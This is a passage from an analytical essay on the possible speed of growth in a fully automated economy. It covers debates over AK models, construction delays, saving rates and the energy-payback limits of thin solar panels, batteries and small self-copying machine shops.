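Critics reply that the slow pace comes from the model's assumptions and data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that a new idea in the model improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, so researchers cannot concentrate on the tasks that hold output back, even though those would be the most profitable to automate. Coey also objects that the model has no separate feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and that using data from the past several decades gives little weight to the progress of the last few years.

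He suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment. This would speed up growth, but how much would depend on which tasks they could do. If they could do every task, adding them would amount to assuming full automation. If they could do only office work, construction and repair would still hold back output.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about when robots will match people at general labour. Its author expects this around the end of this decade, and he reads Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation as implying the 2040s or later. He argues that the elasticity between human and automated tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the scarce input. He also notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

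His main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Most of this evidence concerns work on a computer, and he offers less support for his claim that physical work will follow the same pattern. Jones uses self-driving cars as a counterexample, because the change to them is still under way more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, organised a driverless car race in 2005.

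Growth also depends on which tasks stay human. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of comforting a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Most of these could hold back the growth of gross domestic product without holding back industry, since a steelworks can expand without more kindergarten teachers. But it does need electricians, so industry could double quickly only if machines could do all the awkward repair and installation work at mines, power stations and building sites.

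### Hammond's objections to the AK model

The economist Samuel Hammond criticises the AK growth model in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He argues that it gives steady growth only if the exponent on capital is exactly one, because growth explodes if the exponent is even slightly higher and fades if it is even slightly lower. Economists therefore usually treat the AK model as a toy model.

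This is true over an unlimited period, but it matters much less over a year. Take an economy whose capital doubles every month at first, with an exponent of 0.95 and a constant saving rate. After capital has grown 4,096-fold, it still doubles every six weeks. But with an exponent of 0.77, the sum in Hanson's cautious model, the doubling time would by then be almost seven months.

Hammond also doubts that research can keep growth accelerating. He cites a finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years. Besiroglu and his co-author Ege Erdil had used the same work to argue that growth accelerates even if the exponent on reproducible inputs is as low as 0.68, because research adds another 0.32. Hammond expects the 0.32 to fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. If he is right, the doubling time would stop shrinking. But AK growth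 at a constant rate needs no research, so his objection does not rule out a short doubling time that present technology already allows.

His example of diminishing returns is Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers keeps the value of each one low. In an AK economy, owners would add buildings and equipment along with workers, so labour would not become abundant relative to everything else. The example is more relevant when nobody can add more of some input, such as land.

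Another objection is that the efficiency one business gains by growing may not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but customers eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help make hamburgers. The objection weakens models in which larger economies are automatically more productive. It doesn't affect the basic AK model, which requires only constant returns.

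Finally, Hammond cites research by Thomas Philippon suggesting that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. He expects AI to cause a possibly dramatic but temporary speed-up, and struggles to imagine growth of 30 per cent a year lasting. But Philippon's data come from economies in which people did most of the work that machines could not. They are good evidence of how technology advanced there, but do not show what happens when investment can also expand the workforce.

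### Who would buy the output

Machine workers do not buy consumer goods. Hammond argues that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the economy would be left with unused capital, like empty cities.

But purchases of capital are also demand. In von Neumann's economy, steelworks buy machines and machine makers buy steel, and nothing goes unsold as long as the proportions are right. Hammond accepts that shortfalls in demand are temporary and that governments and central banks can correct them. Investors still need a reason to want the larger economy, such as future consumption or military strength, and they will stop building if that reason disappears. Demand therefore limits what people choose to build rather than what industry can produce.

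A preference for human service is a more lasting limit. Machines can already pour coffee, yet Hammond notes that a barista in Washington earns $17.47 an hour plus tips, several times the average wage in India. Customers in Washington are rich enough to pay for a person to serve them. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their income on services they value because a person provides them.

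The effect on growth depends on how far spending shifts towards human services. Suppose these services always take 20 per cent of spending, their quantity stays fixed, and the output of everything else doubles every month. Total output then grows 80 per cent as fast as everything else and doubles in about five and a half weeks. If the share spent on human services instead keeps rising towards 100 per cent, the growth rate of total output falls towards zero, even though the output of everything else still doubles every month.

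### What a doubling of output would mean

Statisticians need prices to add different goods up into total output. When prices change as fast as they would in such an economy, the choice of which prices to use can affect measured output more than the amounts produced do.

Suppose an economy spends half its income on manufactured goods and half on human services. For a year, manufacturing output doubles every month while the output of services stays the same. The price of manufactured goods relative to services falls to 1/4,096 of its former level, so each still receives half of spending.

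| Method of adding up | Growth of total output over the year |
|---|---|
| Prices at the start of the year | 2,049 times |
| Prices at the end of the year | 2 times |
| Geometric mean of the two | 64 times |

American statisticians use the geometric mean to calculate real gross domestic product. By that measure, the economy has doubled every two months over the year. All three figures are for the same goods and services.

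Hammond argues that a planet made of diamond would add nothing to output if nobody wanted it, and that its diamonds would become as cheap as sand if people could reach them. He thinks growth of 30 per cent a year would have no meaning if people lived in virtual worlds where they could have anything for the price of electricity.

These are good reasons not to equate output with welfare, but they do not limit physical production, which Binder's estimates for American industry measure. Someone who says the economy could double in a month should specify whether they mean physical output or gross domestic product, because the two could grow at very different speeds.

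### Growth so far and dates for full automation

American growth is still within its usual range. In August 2026, Conversable Economist still described 2 per cent a year as a good summary of growth in income per person, and found strong reasons to expect only modest effects from AI for a decade or two. In September, Korinek and colleagues described the effects on the labour market as relatively muted, although the use of AI had grown rapidly. They said this could mean that AI will have small effects or that large ones have barely begun.

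Today's growth rate is weak evidence against a later explosion, because the sceptics' model predicts ordinary growth until machines have taken over most of the tasks that hold output back. But it does count against the view that rapid AI progress alone is enough to speed up the whole economy at once.

Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. AI raises 2030 output by 1.6 per cent in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent in the middle one and 32 per cent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, a rate that would double it in about five years. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so it does not show what full automation would do.

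Researchers disagree by decades about when full automation will come. In 2023 Besiroglu thought it about 80 per cent likely that AI would match human abilities in general this century, and expected automation to be concentrated around mid-century. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation also reaches full automation around then, while their slower one takes until the next century. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whatever work growth requires, and the economy to grow by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

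## Construction delays and saving

The AK formula assumes that a new machine starts working as soon as its owner has paid for it, but builders need months or years to put up a factory, fit it out and test it. The modeller also has to choose the share of output that people reinvest, because the formula doesn't determine it. Both simplifications matter more as the doubling time shortens. For example, a three-month construction delay spans three doublings in an economy that doubles every month.

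### Growth with a delay

*Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of mathematical methods, traces economists' study of construction delays back to William Stanley Jevons in 1871 and Michał Kalecki in 1935. It also cites company data showing that firms take about two years on average to install a new plant, in both booms and slumps.

Let B again be the yearly output of a unit of working capital, and let τ be the delay in years. Suppose people reinvest all output and nothing wears out. The capital that starts work today is then the output of τ years ago, when the stock K was smaller:

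new capital per year at time t = B × K(t − τ)

If the stock grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller τ years ago by the factor e^(−gτ), where e is again 2.718. Dividing both sides by today's stock gives

g = B e^(−gτ)

Without a construction delay, the growth rate g equals B. A delay makes g lower than B, because the capital that starts work today was paid for when the economy was smaller. This effect is stronger when growth is faster, since the economy was then even smaller relative to its size today.

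Bambi (2008) proved in *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build* that an AK economy with a construction delay has a single steady growth path and approaches it through oscillations. A burst of investment produces a burst of new factories after the delay, and their output can be invested in another burst. So an economy with a steady long-run doubling time could still grow in waves for a while.

Taking logarithms of the formula shows how little productivity helps once the delay is long:

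g = ln(B/g) / τ

B now appears only inside a logarithm. The table raises it tenfold at each step.

| Output per year per unit of capital (B) | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 12 months | 14 months |
| 6.9 | 37 days | 80 days |
| 69 | 3.7 days | 30 days |
| 690 | 9 hours | 17 days |
| 6,900 | 53 minutes | 11 days |

At today's productivity, the delay adds two months to the doubling time. Further down the table, the delay determines nearly all of the doubling time. Making capital a hundred times more productive, from 69 to 6,900, speeds up growth less than threefold. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) similarly concludes that installation time limits a single industry's growth when installing equipment takes much longer than earning the money for it.

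### What a month, a week and a day would require

The formula is easier to use when solved for B. During the delay the economy doubles once per doubling time, so

required B = g × 2^(delay / doubling time)

The payback times below run from the moment the capital starts producing.

| Doubling time | Delay | Required B with no delay | Required B with the delay | Longest payback time with no delay | Longest payback time with the delay |
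|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 8.3 | 67 | 6 weeks | 5.5 days |
| 1 week | 1 month | 36 | 740 | 10 days | 12 hours |
| 1 day | 1 week | 253 | 32,000 | 1.4 days | 16 minutes |

These numbers are extreme because most of the capital is unfinished. In the monthly case, the economy has seven machines under construction for every working machine, which has to supply the materials for all seven. The ratio is 19 to one in the weekly case and 127 to one in the daily case.

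With the two-year delay typical of companies today, monthly doubling would require a payback time of under a quarter of a second. It would therefore take much faster construction as well as better machines. If builders cut the delay to one month, B would only have to be twice as high as with no delay, and a payback time of three weeks would be enough.

The formula may be too strict, because it assumes that every project takes equally long. Some of the models in the survey spread the effect of an investment over time. Suppose that a project is equally likely to finish on any day, however long it has already taken, and that the average delay is τ. The requirement then becomes

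required B = g × (1 + gτ)

For monthly doubling with an average delay of three months, B falls from 67 to 26, and the payback time rises from 5.5 days to two weeks. In this version, more than a quarter of projects finish within their first month, and their output supports much of the growth. This version is reasonable if investors can favour quick projects. It fails if every project needs a slow component, such as a foundation whose concrete has to set, because a minimum delay brings back the exponential penalty.

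### Delays in present-day industry

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accounted for construction delays by raising the amount of capital each industry needs. Official figures already include a little of the cost of waiting, since investors tie up money while a factory is being built. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a two-year wait adds about 10 per cent to the cost of capital. When the economy grows at 0.8 a year, the same wait multiplies the cost by almost five.

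He used separate delays for structures and equipment. The table shows the resulting growth rates per year, assuming emergency-level plant hours and his central prices for robots and computing.

| Equipment delay | No delay for structures | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
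| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Even with the longest delays in the table, industry doubles in a year and a half. The delays slow growth only modestly because a few months is short compared with a doubling time of about a year.

Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish large structures in three to six months. Materials wait on average for only about half the construction time, because builders add them gradually until the factory opens.

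His main results assume average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures, the latter corresponding to about a year of construction. Once higher mining and fuel costs are allowed for, these delays lower the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59 at emergency-level hours, and from 1.20 to 0.95 if plants run every hour of the week. The drop is larger in the second case because the same delays reduce growth more when the economy is growing faster.

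Assuming that construction takes a year is cautious by Binder's own standards. But the Shanghai factory is a single case, and its builders could draw on spare cranes, cement and machine tools, which an economy would not have if every company were building at once.

The same delays would be a far greater obstacle to doubling every month. A six-month delay would effectively make structures cost 64 times as much, and a one-month delay would make equipment cost twice as much. Binder found that structures and other capital have roughly equal weight in the fastest-growing economy, so the average multiplier would be about 33. B would then have to be around 270, about 350 times the 0.79 he calculated before accounting for delays. Without delays, a tenfold improvement would be enough.

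Owners would avoid buildings that cost 64 times as much. If they could put all equipment outdoors or in shelters built within a month, the required B would drop to 17. At this pace, avoiding structures that are slow to build would help far more than improving machine tools such as lathes.

### How much people would choose to save

All the rates so far assume that people reinvest everything. Economists often describe the choice between consuming now and later with a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

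g = (r − p) / h

- g is the growth rate of consumption, which in steady growth is also the growth rate of output.
- r is the return on capital after wear, or the interest rate. In Binder's economy it equals the growth rate with full reinvestment.
- p is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount future wellbeing simply because it lies in the future.
- h measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If h is 1, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. If h is 2, the extra dollar is worth a quarter as much.

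The rule comes from comparing a dollar spent today with the same dollar invested. The investment grows at the rate r, but the value its owner places on each dollar falls at the rate p because of impatience, and at the rate hg because the owner will be richer when the investment pays out. People shift consumption between the present and the future until these effects cancel, so that r = p + hg.

With saving of this kind, Binder's growth rate at emergency-level hours falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, and the doubling time rises from 14 months to 2.2 years. When plants run every hour of the week, growth falls from 0.95 to 0.57 a year. This saving behaviour slows his economy more than construction delays do. The figures fit an h of about 1.5 and an impatience of about 10 per cent a year, and imply that people reinvest roughly half of output.

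Both values are open to dispute. Binder cites estimates of h from about 1 to 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. An impatience of 10 per cent is high by ordinary standards, but he points out that people may discount the future heavily if they fear a catastrophe. With an impatience of 3 per cent, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.56 a year and double in 15 months if h were 1, or grow at 0.28 a year and double in two and a half years if h were 2.

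By the same rule, monthly doubling implies an interest rate r of 8.35 a year if impatience is 3 per cent and h is 1. Someone who borrows $1 at that rate owes about $4,200 after a year. If impatience is 10 per cent and h is 1.5, r is 12.6 and the debt is about $290,000. Lenders would require these rates because they expect to be 4,096 times richer when the borrower repays them, and another dollar will then add almost nothing to their well-being.

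Capital has to earn that return, and the construction delay makes this harder. At an interest rate of 12.6 and a delay of three months, B has to be about 290. The payback time is then 30 hours, and people reinvest only 23 per cent of output. If they reinvested everything, a payback time of 5.5 days would be enough. These figures extrapolate the Ramsey rule a long way, since economists estimated h from people whose consumption grows by a few per cent a year.

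### Impatience and wealth as limits on investment

Hanson used the same rule in his 1998 article on explosive growth to ask what limits investment. He added one further quantity, i, the share of an investment's total benefit that goes to the investor. The rest goes to other people, for example to competitors who copy a new design. With population growing at the rate n and a share s of all capital making more capital, his equations give

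total growth = s (p − hn) / (i − hs)

The article presents this as growth per person, but his figures for 1995 fit only if it is total growth. He set p at 3 per cent, n at 1.4 per cent, h at 1 and i at one-half. The top row below is his estimate for 1995 after subtracting wear, and the other rows are the formula's results for higher rates of saving.

| Share of capital used to make more capital | Total return per year, including benefits to others | Growth of the economy per year |
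|---|---|---|
| 34% (1995) | 10% | 3.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 49% | 160% | 78% |
| 49.9% | 1,600% | 800% |

Near the top of the table, impatience limits growth. A small rise in returns leads people to save much more, so better technology mainly increases saving, and returns stay close to the rate that impatient people demand. Towards the bottom, people already save almost as much as they ever will. The world's total wealth then limits investment, and better technology directly raises returns and growth. Monthly doubling is at the very end of this range, where saving is within about a tenth of a percentage point of its maximum.

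A few brilliant inventions would not move the economy from slow to fast growth. Hanson argued that investors race to be first with a promising project, so they start as soon as it offers an ordinary return and lose the extra profit they could have made by waiting. A technology can raise growth a great deal only if it improves the least profitable project still worth funding, which means improving almost every kind of capital.

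Hanson also noted that saving, measured relative to i, had risen from 34 per cent in 1825 to 68 per cent in 1995, and would approach 100 per cent around 2150 if the trend continued. In a published comment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that this extrapolation rested on three usable data points, and that people might have saved more only because their savings had become safer. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was weak. The two limits do not depend on the extrapolation, but they assume that people's preferences stay roughly as they are.

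### Whether competition would force people to save

Binder suspects that the Ramsey rule understates saving, because it describes a single planner with no rivals. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at up to 0.8 a year, and the first reinvests everything while the second reinvests half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. If the maximum pace were a monthly doubling, the first would be twice as large after two months and 64 times as large after a year, so the second would have much less time to notice that it was falling behind.

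Something similar can happen inside a country without any rivalry, because people who save more come to own more of the capital. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models an economy in which AI shifts income towards capital owners, who save a large share of it. Average saving could therefore rise even if nobody became more patient. The capital owners' saving gradually lowers the interest rate, which makes further investment easier to fund.

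The argument from competition explains why a country would fear falling behind, but a country that reinvests everything leaves its people nothing to consume, and its government may not survive that for long. The pressure to reinvest also fades if one country gets so far ahead that it has no serious rival, or if rivals agree on limits and can check that everyone keeps to them. AI Frontiers argues that such limits probably would not last, because every other country would also have to be stopped from importing or building the robots.

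Rivalry can also waste capital. A country that expects an attack will build weapons and shelters, which do not make more factories. A slower-growing neighbour may prefer to bomb a rival's power stations while it still can. Competitors in Hanson's races also destroy part of the value they are competing for by starting too soon. So competition makes high saving more likely, but an economy may still not come close to reinvesting everything.

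### From today's economy to an automated one

An automated sector that doubles every year, or every month, would at first be a tiny part of the economy. Suppose people divert a constant share f of today's output, Y, to building it, and the sector reinvests everything it produces. Its capital K then changes according to

change in K per year = gK + fY

The sector starts from nothing, and its yearly output gK matches the old economy's after ln(1 + 1/f)/g years, at which point total output has doubled.

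| Share of today's output diverted to the automated sector | Time until total output has doubled, if the sector grows at 0.59 a year | The same, if the sector doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 years | 3.5 months |
| 1% | 7.8 years | 6.7 months |
| 0.1% | 11.7 years | 10 months |

Cutting the share invested a hundredfold only triples the wait, because the sector soon provides most of the investment for its own growth.

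This calculation assumes that the old economy can supply whatever the new sector needs, but the old economy makes mostly consumer goods and services. Binder therefore also modelled the change across 71 separate industries, with a planner who divides each one's output between consumption and new capacity. According to AI Frontiers, electricity generation, which is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand, would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Overall production would take several years to double for the first time, even though the automated sector would grow quickly throughout.

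Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive in the early years, because investors would outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction crews. Idle factories would start up again, and more people might work in them than before. A higher saving rate would not quickly relieve the shortage of tools and crews, because restaurants that lose customers when people save more cannot easily be converted to make steel.

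Caballero's model gives a reason to doubt Binder's expectation that investment will surge once machines can do all the work. In the model, the economy can settle in a state with little AI capital or in one with a lot. Investors who price companies correctly in the low-capital state never fund the move to the other. The move requires a period in which they overvalue AI companies, and the resulting boom leaves behind real capital that keeps the economy in the richer state. If full automation has to begin the same way, its start depends on investor sentiment as well as technology.

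A sector that doubled every month would also be slow to start, because today's builders would have to build its first factories, and they usually take a year or two to finish one.

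## The physical minimum: can self-reproduction take weeks or days?

Binder's range of four to eight months assumes production methods that industry uses now or has used before. New methods could be faster, but the laws of thermodynamics set a minimum for the energy any method needs to make a material. Binder has since used that minimum to estimate how quickly an energy supply could reproduce itself.

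### How one sector can hold back the rest

Suppose that adding one unit to the yearly energy supply takes T units of energy, counting everything from mining the ore to installing the equipment. T is then the payback time of the energy sector in years. If the energy supply grows at a rate g, building the new capacity uses up a share gT of all energy. That share cannot exceed one, so

g ≤ 1/T

The same limit applies to steel, machine tools and anything else the economy needs in order to grow.

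In the earlier example with machines and energy, each unit of yearly energy supply takes 2.5 machines, and making those machines takes 0.5 units of energy, so energy alone limits growth to 2 per year. Machines have a payback time of 0.75 years, which limits growth to 1.33 per year. The economy grew at 0.8 per year before wear, below both limits, because each sector has to supply the other as well as itself.

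Binder calculated these limits from the American tables for 2017. He assumed full automation, emergency-level hours, no equipment that exists only for human workers, and no construction delays.

| Sector | Payback time with today's energy sources | Growth limit per year | Payback time if electrified with current solar panels | Growth limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 9.0 | 4 days | 89 |
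| Electric power | 30 days | 12.3 | 1.6 years | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20.1 | 19 days | 19.0 |
| Computing | 10 days | 35.8 | 10 days | 35.6 |
| Whole economy | – | 1.15 | – | 0.48 |

An economy that ran on today's solar panels would take at least 13 months to double, however much its other industries improved. AI Frontiers estimates that, at today's costs, an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would have a doubling time closer to two years than one. Fossil fuels allow faster growth, but burning them would damage the climate long before the reserves ran out.

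The table also shows how loose these limits can be. With today's energy sources, the slowest sector would allow the economy to double every four weeks, but the whole economy takes seven months. Even free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because the economy would still have to reproduce its steelworks and machine shops. Doubling in weeks therefore requires a fast energy supply, but that alone is far from enough.

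### The energy in a kilogram of material

Most metals occur in nature bound to oxygen or sulphur, and separating them takes energy. Chemists can calculate the minimum, called the Gibbs free energy, from standard tables. For steel it is about 6.6 megajoules per kilogram, compared with the 13 that industry uses now. For aluminium it is 29, compared with 76. The industrial figures include the heat that power stations lose when they burn fuel to make electricity, so an electrified economy would need less. The best iron and aluminium plants are already within a factor of about two of the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that gap.

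Some materials take a lot of energy to produce even though the theoretical minimum is low. Copper ore contains sulphur, and oxidising the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal takes, so in theory producing copper needs no outside energy. But producing a tonne of copper means digging up and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock. Producing titanium also takes far more energy than the minimum, and every attempt to replace the present process has failed.

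Binder estimates that even perfect processes would cut the energy needed to make a solar power system by only a factor of three or four. Any larger improvement has to come from using less material.

### A solar panel built to last a year

Today's silicon solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Most of their weight helps them survive decades outdoors, but that durability is wasted in a fast-growing economy. Binder, with help from Claude, therefore designed a panel to last one year.

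The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Robots would roll it out over the ground, like the sheeting farmers use to suppress weeds, and fix it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. Each layer is half a micrometre thick and captures about 99 per cent of the light it can use. The rest of the film mainly protects these layers from water, ultraviolet light and scratches.

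A square metre weighs 100 grams and takes 4.08 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it receives about 200 watts, averaged over day and night. It converts a quarter of that into electricity and loses a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and its own wiring, which leaves 40 watts. The payback time is therefore

4,080,000 joules / 40 watts = 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

Greater efficiency would not help much, because even the theoretical maximum for a panel with two absorbing layers, about 46 per cent, would not quite halve the payback time. The larger uncertainty is whether the panel would work as designed. Nobody yet makes perovskite panels of this type on a large scale, and the film would have to keep moisture out for a year.

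### Wires and batteries

Converters and cables raise the payback time to 1.7 days, even if the factory stands next to the panels and works only while the sun shines. Running an aluminium smelter at night or at the other end of a country also requires batteries or long power lines, which add much more.

| Distance from panels to factories | Payback time without storage | Payback time with storage | With storage and perfect material processes |
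|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days | 9.9 days |

At 1,000 km, cables, converters, pylons and power lines account for nearly two-thirds of the energy invested in the system with storage. Batteries reduce the total at this distance because they let the line carry a steady current. Without them, the line must be sized for the noon peak and carries nothing at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal to deliver the same average power.

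Energy storage is hard to build with little energy because the strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of material can hold and also determines how much energy it takes to produce that material. Binder avoids most of this energy use by choosing iron ore, which needs little processing. His batteries store energy by turning the ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 per cent of the energy that goes in, so the system needs extra panels. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90 per cent but need about ten times as much manufactured material for the same storage. The iron battery's catalyst has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year.

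### Counting the factories

These payback times include the energy that goes into the panels, lines and batteries, but not the energy that goes into the factories that make them. Fast growth means that the energy used to build a factory is spread over fewer products, as is the cost of robot factories, because the average factory in an economy growing at rate g is only 1/g old.

An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the metal it produces in a year takes 62 terajoules to make. After 16 days, making metal in the cell has used as much energy as building it did. If the economy doubles every 13 days, the average cell is only 19 days old, and building cells adds more than 80 per cent to the energy needed to make aluminium.

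Binder made similar estimates for 36 processes and added them up:

payback time = T₀ + gC

T₀ is the payback time if factories cost nothing, and C measures how much energy the factories add. For a 1,000 km system with storage, T₀ is 10.4 days and C is 154 when time is in days. At the fastest possible growth the energy supply does nothing except reproduce itself, so g times the payback time equals one:

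g (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or 20 per year, so the energy supply doubles in 13 days. The last column of the next table adds the time needed to process materials and build the factories.

| Design | Shortest doubling time, counting factories | Shortest doubling time, counting factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km, no storage | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| 0 km, with storage | 7.3 days | 10 days |
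| 1,000 km, with storage | 13 days | 16 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 19 days | 23 days |

Most of the materials spend only a day or two in processing. Refining copper takes about a week, but copper accounts for little of the system's energy. Claude estimated that robots could build most of the factories in two to three weeks. Smelting cells and kilns could take up to five weeks, because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly. These estimates exclude transport between sites. The doubling time stays between about ten days and a month even when as much as twelve days is allowed for every step in the supply chain.

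The factory designs are more speculative than the chemistry. Most use between a sixth as much capital as the closest present-day industry and the same amount, while the lorries use a nineteenth as much because they never stop. If the factories needed as much capital as their American counterparts did in 2017, the 1,000 km system with storage would take 32 days to double, before counting any delays. A two-week doubling time therefore depends on lighter factories as well as thinner panels.

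Binder chose solar power because it comes in small units. Nuclear and fossil-fuel plants could in principle also generate, within days or weeks, as much energy as it took to build them, but nuclear plants are large and slow to build.

### Chips, robots and other complex machinery

All these doubling times are limits set by energy alone, and they assume that no other sector takes longer to double. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which need longer supply chains and more delicate manufacturing. Nobody has estimated a physical minimum for them comparable to the one for solar power.

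The solar design's converters would normally use silicon carbide switches, but the crystals grow too slowly for a rapidly doubling economy. Binder substituted ordinary silicon, which requires a magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy. Even the plant that makes the silicon switches has to run for 151 days before it has used as much energy as it took to build, almost ten times as long as the smelting cell. This matters little for a power grid, which needs few switches, but it could matter more for robots and data centres, which need many chips.

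In a forum comment under the username djbinder, Binder doubted that semiconductors would hold back an economy using present technology, because they make up a small share of the capital it needs and a larger chip industry can compensate for long production times. This argument is convincing when output doubles every year. If turning raw silicon into a working server takes three months, the industry has to start 19 per cent more chips than it would if production were instant. With monthly doubling it has to start eight times as many, which might still be feasible, since data centres make up only 0.5 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. With weekly doubling it has to start about 8,000 times as many, and no expansion could make up for the delay.

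### What living things show

Organisms are the only complete self-reproducing systems anyone has observed. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, duckweeds, a family of floating plants, can double their mass in less than 48 hours, fruit flies in less than a week, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* in under ten minutes.

Davidson and Hadshar use such cases in their Forethought note to estimate the top speed of an industrial explosion. They set bacteria aside as too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations double in days. Rats are stronger and more capable, and their populations double in about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. A summary posted with the note's forum version applies this range to microscopic robots.

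The comparison is weaker for animals than for plants. A fruit fly eats sugar and yeast that other organisms have made, and a rat eats grain. Their doubling times leave out the fields that grow their food, just as the copying time of a 3D printer leaves out the chemical plant that makes its plastic. Duckweed is a better model because it builds itself from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. It shows that matter can copy itself from these inputs in under two days. But duckweed is mostly a thin layer on a pond, and it doesn't generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or build anything that bears heavy loads. An industrial economy has to do all of these, and power lines alone can add more than a week to the payback time of a solar panel.

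Others think self-reproduction could be faster than the biological figures. A reader of the Forethought note asked why anyone would expect evolution to have found the fastest possible doubling time, since a cheetah's speed does not limit a robot's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to think it has not. Evolution cannot produce infrastructure that is a disadvantage at first, even if it would allow faster reproduction later. Engineers could build such infrastructure, for instance a large smelter that produces nothing for a month and then supplies thousands of machines.

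Both objections are sound, so the doubling time of a fruit fly is neither a minimum nor a reliable estimate for industry. The note's other method is no more precise. It extends the experience curves for robot costs until robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, which gives a doubling time of a few days in the cautious case and less than a second in the aggressive one. The aggressive result is impossible for any system that has to mine and move ore to copy itself.

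### Smaller machines

Bacteria reproduce faster than rats partly because they are smaller, and machines may follow a similar rule. If every part of a machine shrinks to a fifth of its length and still moves at the same speed, each movement takes a fifth of the time. A kilogram of small machinery can therefore process five times as much material per day as a kilogram of large machinery.

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) estimated that one machinist would need about a year to make all the machines in an ordinary machine shop, which weigh about six tonnes. A professional machinist agreed. Robot arms could work around the clock, four times as many hours as a person, but he assumed they would be clumsy and take twice as long over each task, so the job would take six months. Shrinking the shop to a fifth of its length, so that it weighs 50 kilograms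 and fits into a cubic metre, would reduce the time to five weeks.

Small shops could make small parts for one another through most of the build-up and switch to full-sized machines near the end. But some equipment does not shrink well. Electric motors and ovens have to be larger in proportion, and a steelworks has a minimum size because a small pot of molten steel cools too quickly. Feynman guesses that the smallest practical steelworks would serve about 15,000 of his machine shops.

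Feynman's five-week estimate also starts from steel castings and a one-kilogram package of electronics and other parts from outside. One commenter thought almost all the difficulty lay in those inputs, especially the electronics. Another pointed out that companies use plastics and hard carbide tools because they are cheaper, so a simplified shop without them would be less efficient. Feynman answered that he was aiming for the shortest copying time, not the lowest cost. That aim is reasonable in a fast-growing economy, but his estimate covers only the stage of production where small size helps most.

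It does give a rough idea of how much energy complex machinery needs. Each shop draws 3 kilowatts, so making a copy takes about 9 gigajoules, or 180 megajoules per kilogram, which is 14 times the energy in the steel. A forum commenter called lorentz manifold has suggested that an automated industry would take about twice as long to double as the energy payback time of its solar panels, because the machines use all the panels' power and take about as much energy per watt to make as the panels do. That rule fails for very thin panels, which take much less energy per watt to make than the machines. Feynman's shop takes 3 megajoules to make for each watt it uses, while Binder's 1,000 km solar system with storage takes 0.9 for each watt it delivers. Together they have a payback time of about 45 days and could double in a month. This rough estimate leaves out chip factories, steelworks and all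 delays, but it suggests that machinery, not energy, would limit the speed of growth once panels became thin enough.

The effect of size also shows up in a much wider comparison. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted the replication times of 126 species and nine machines or machine designs against their mass. The trend is

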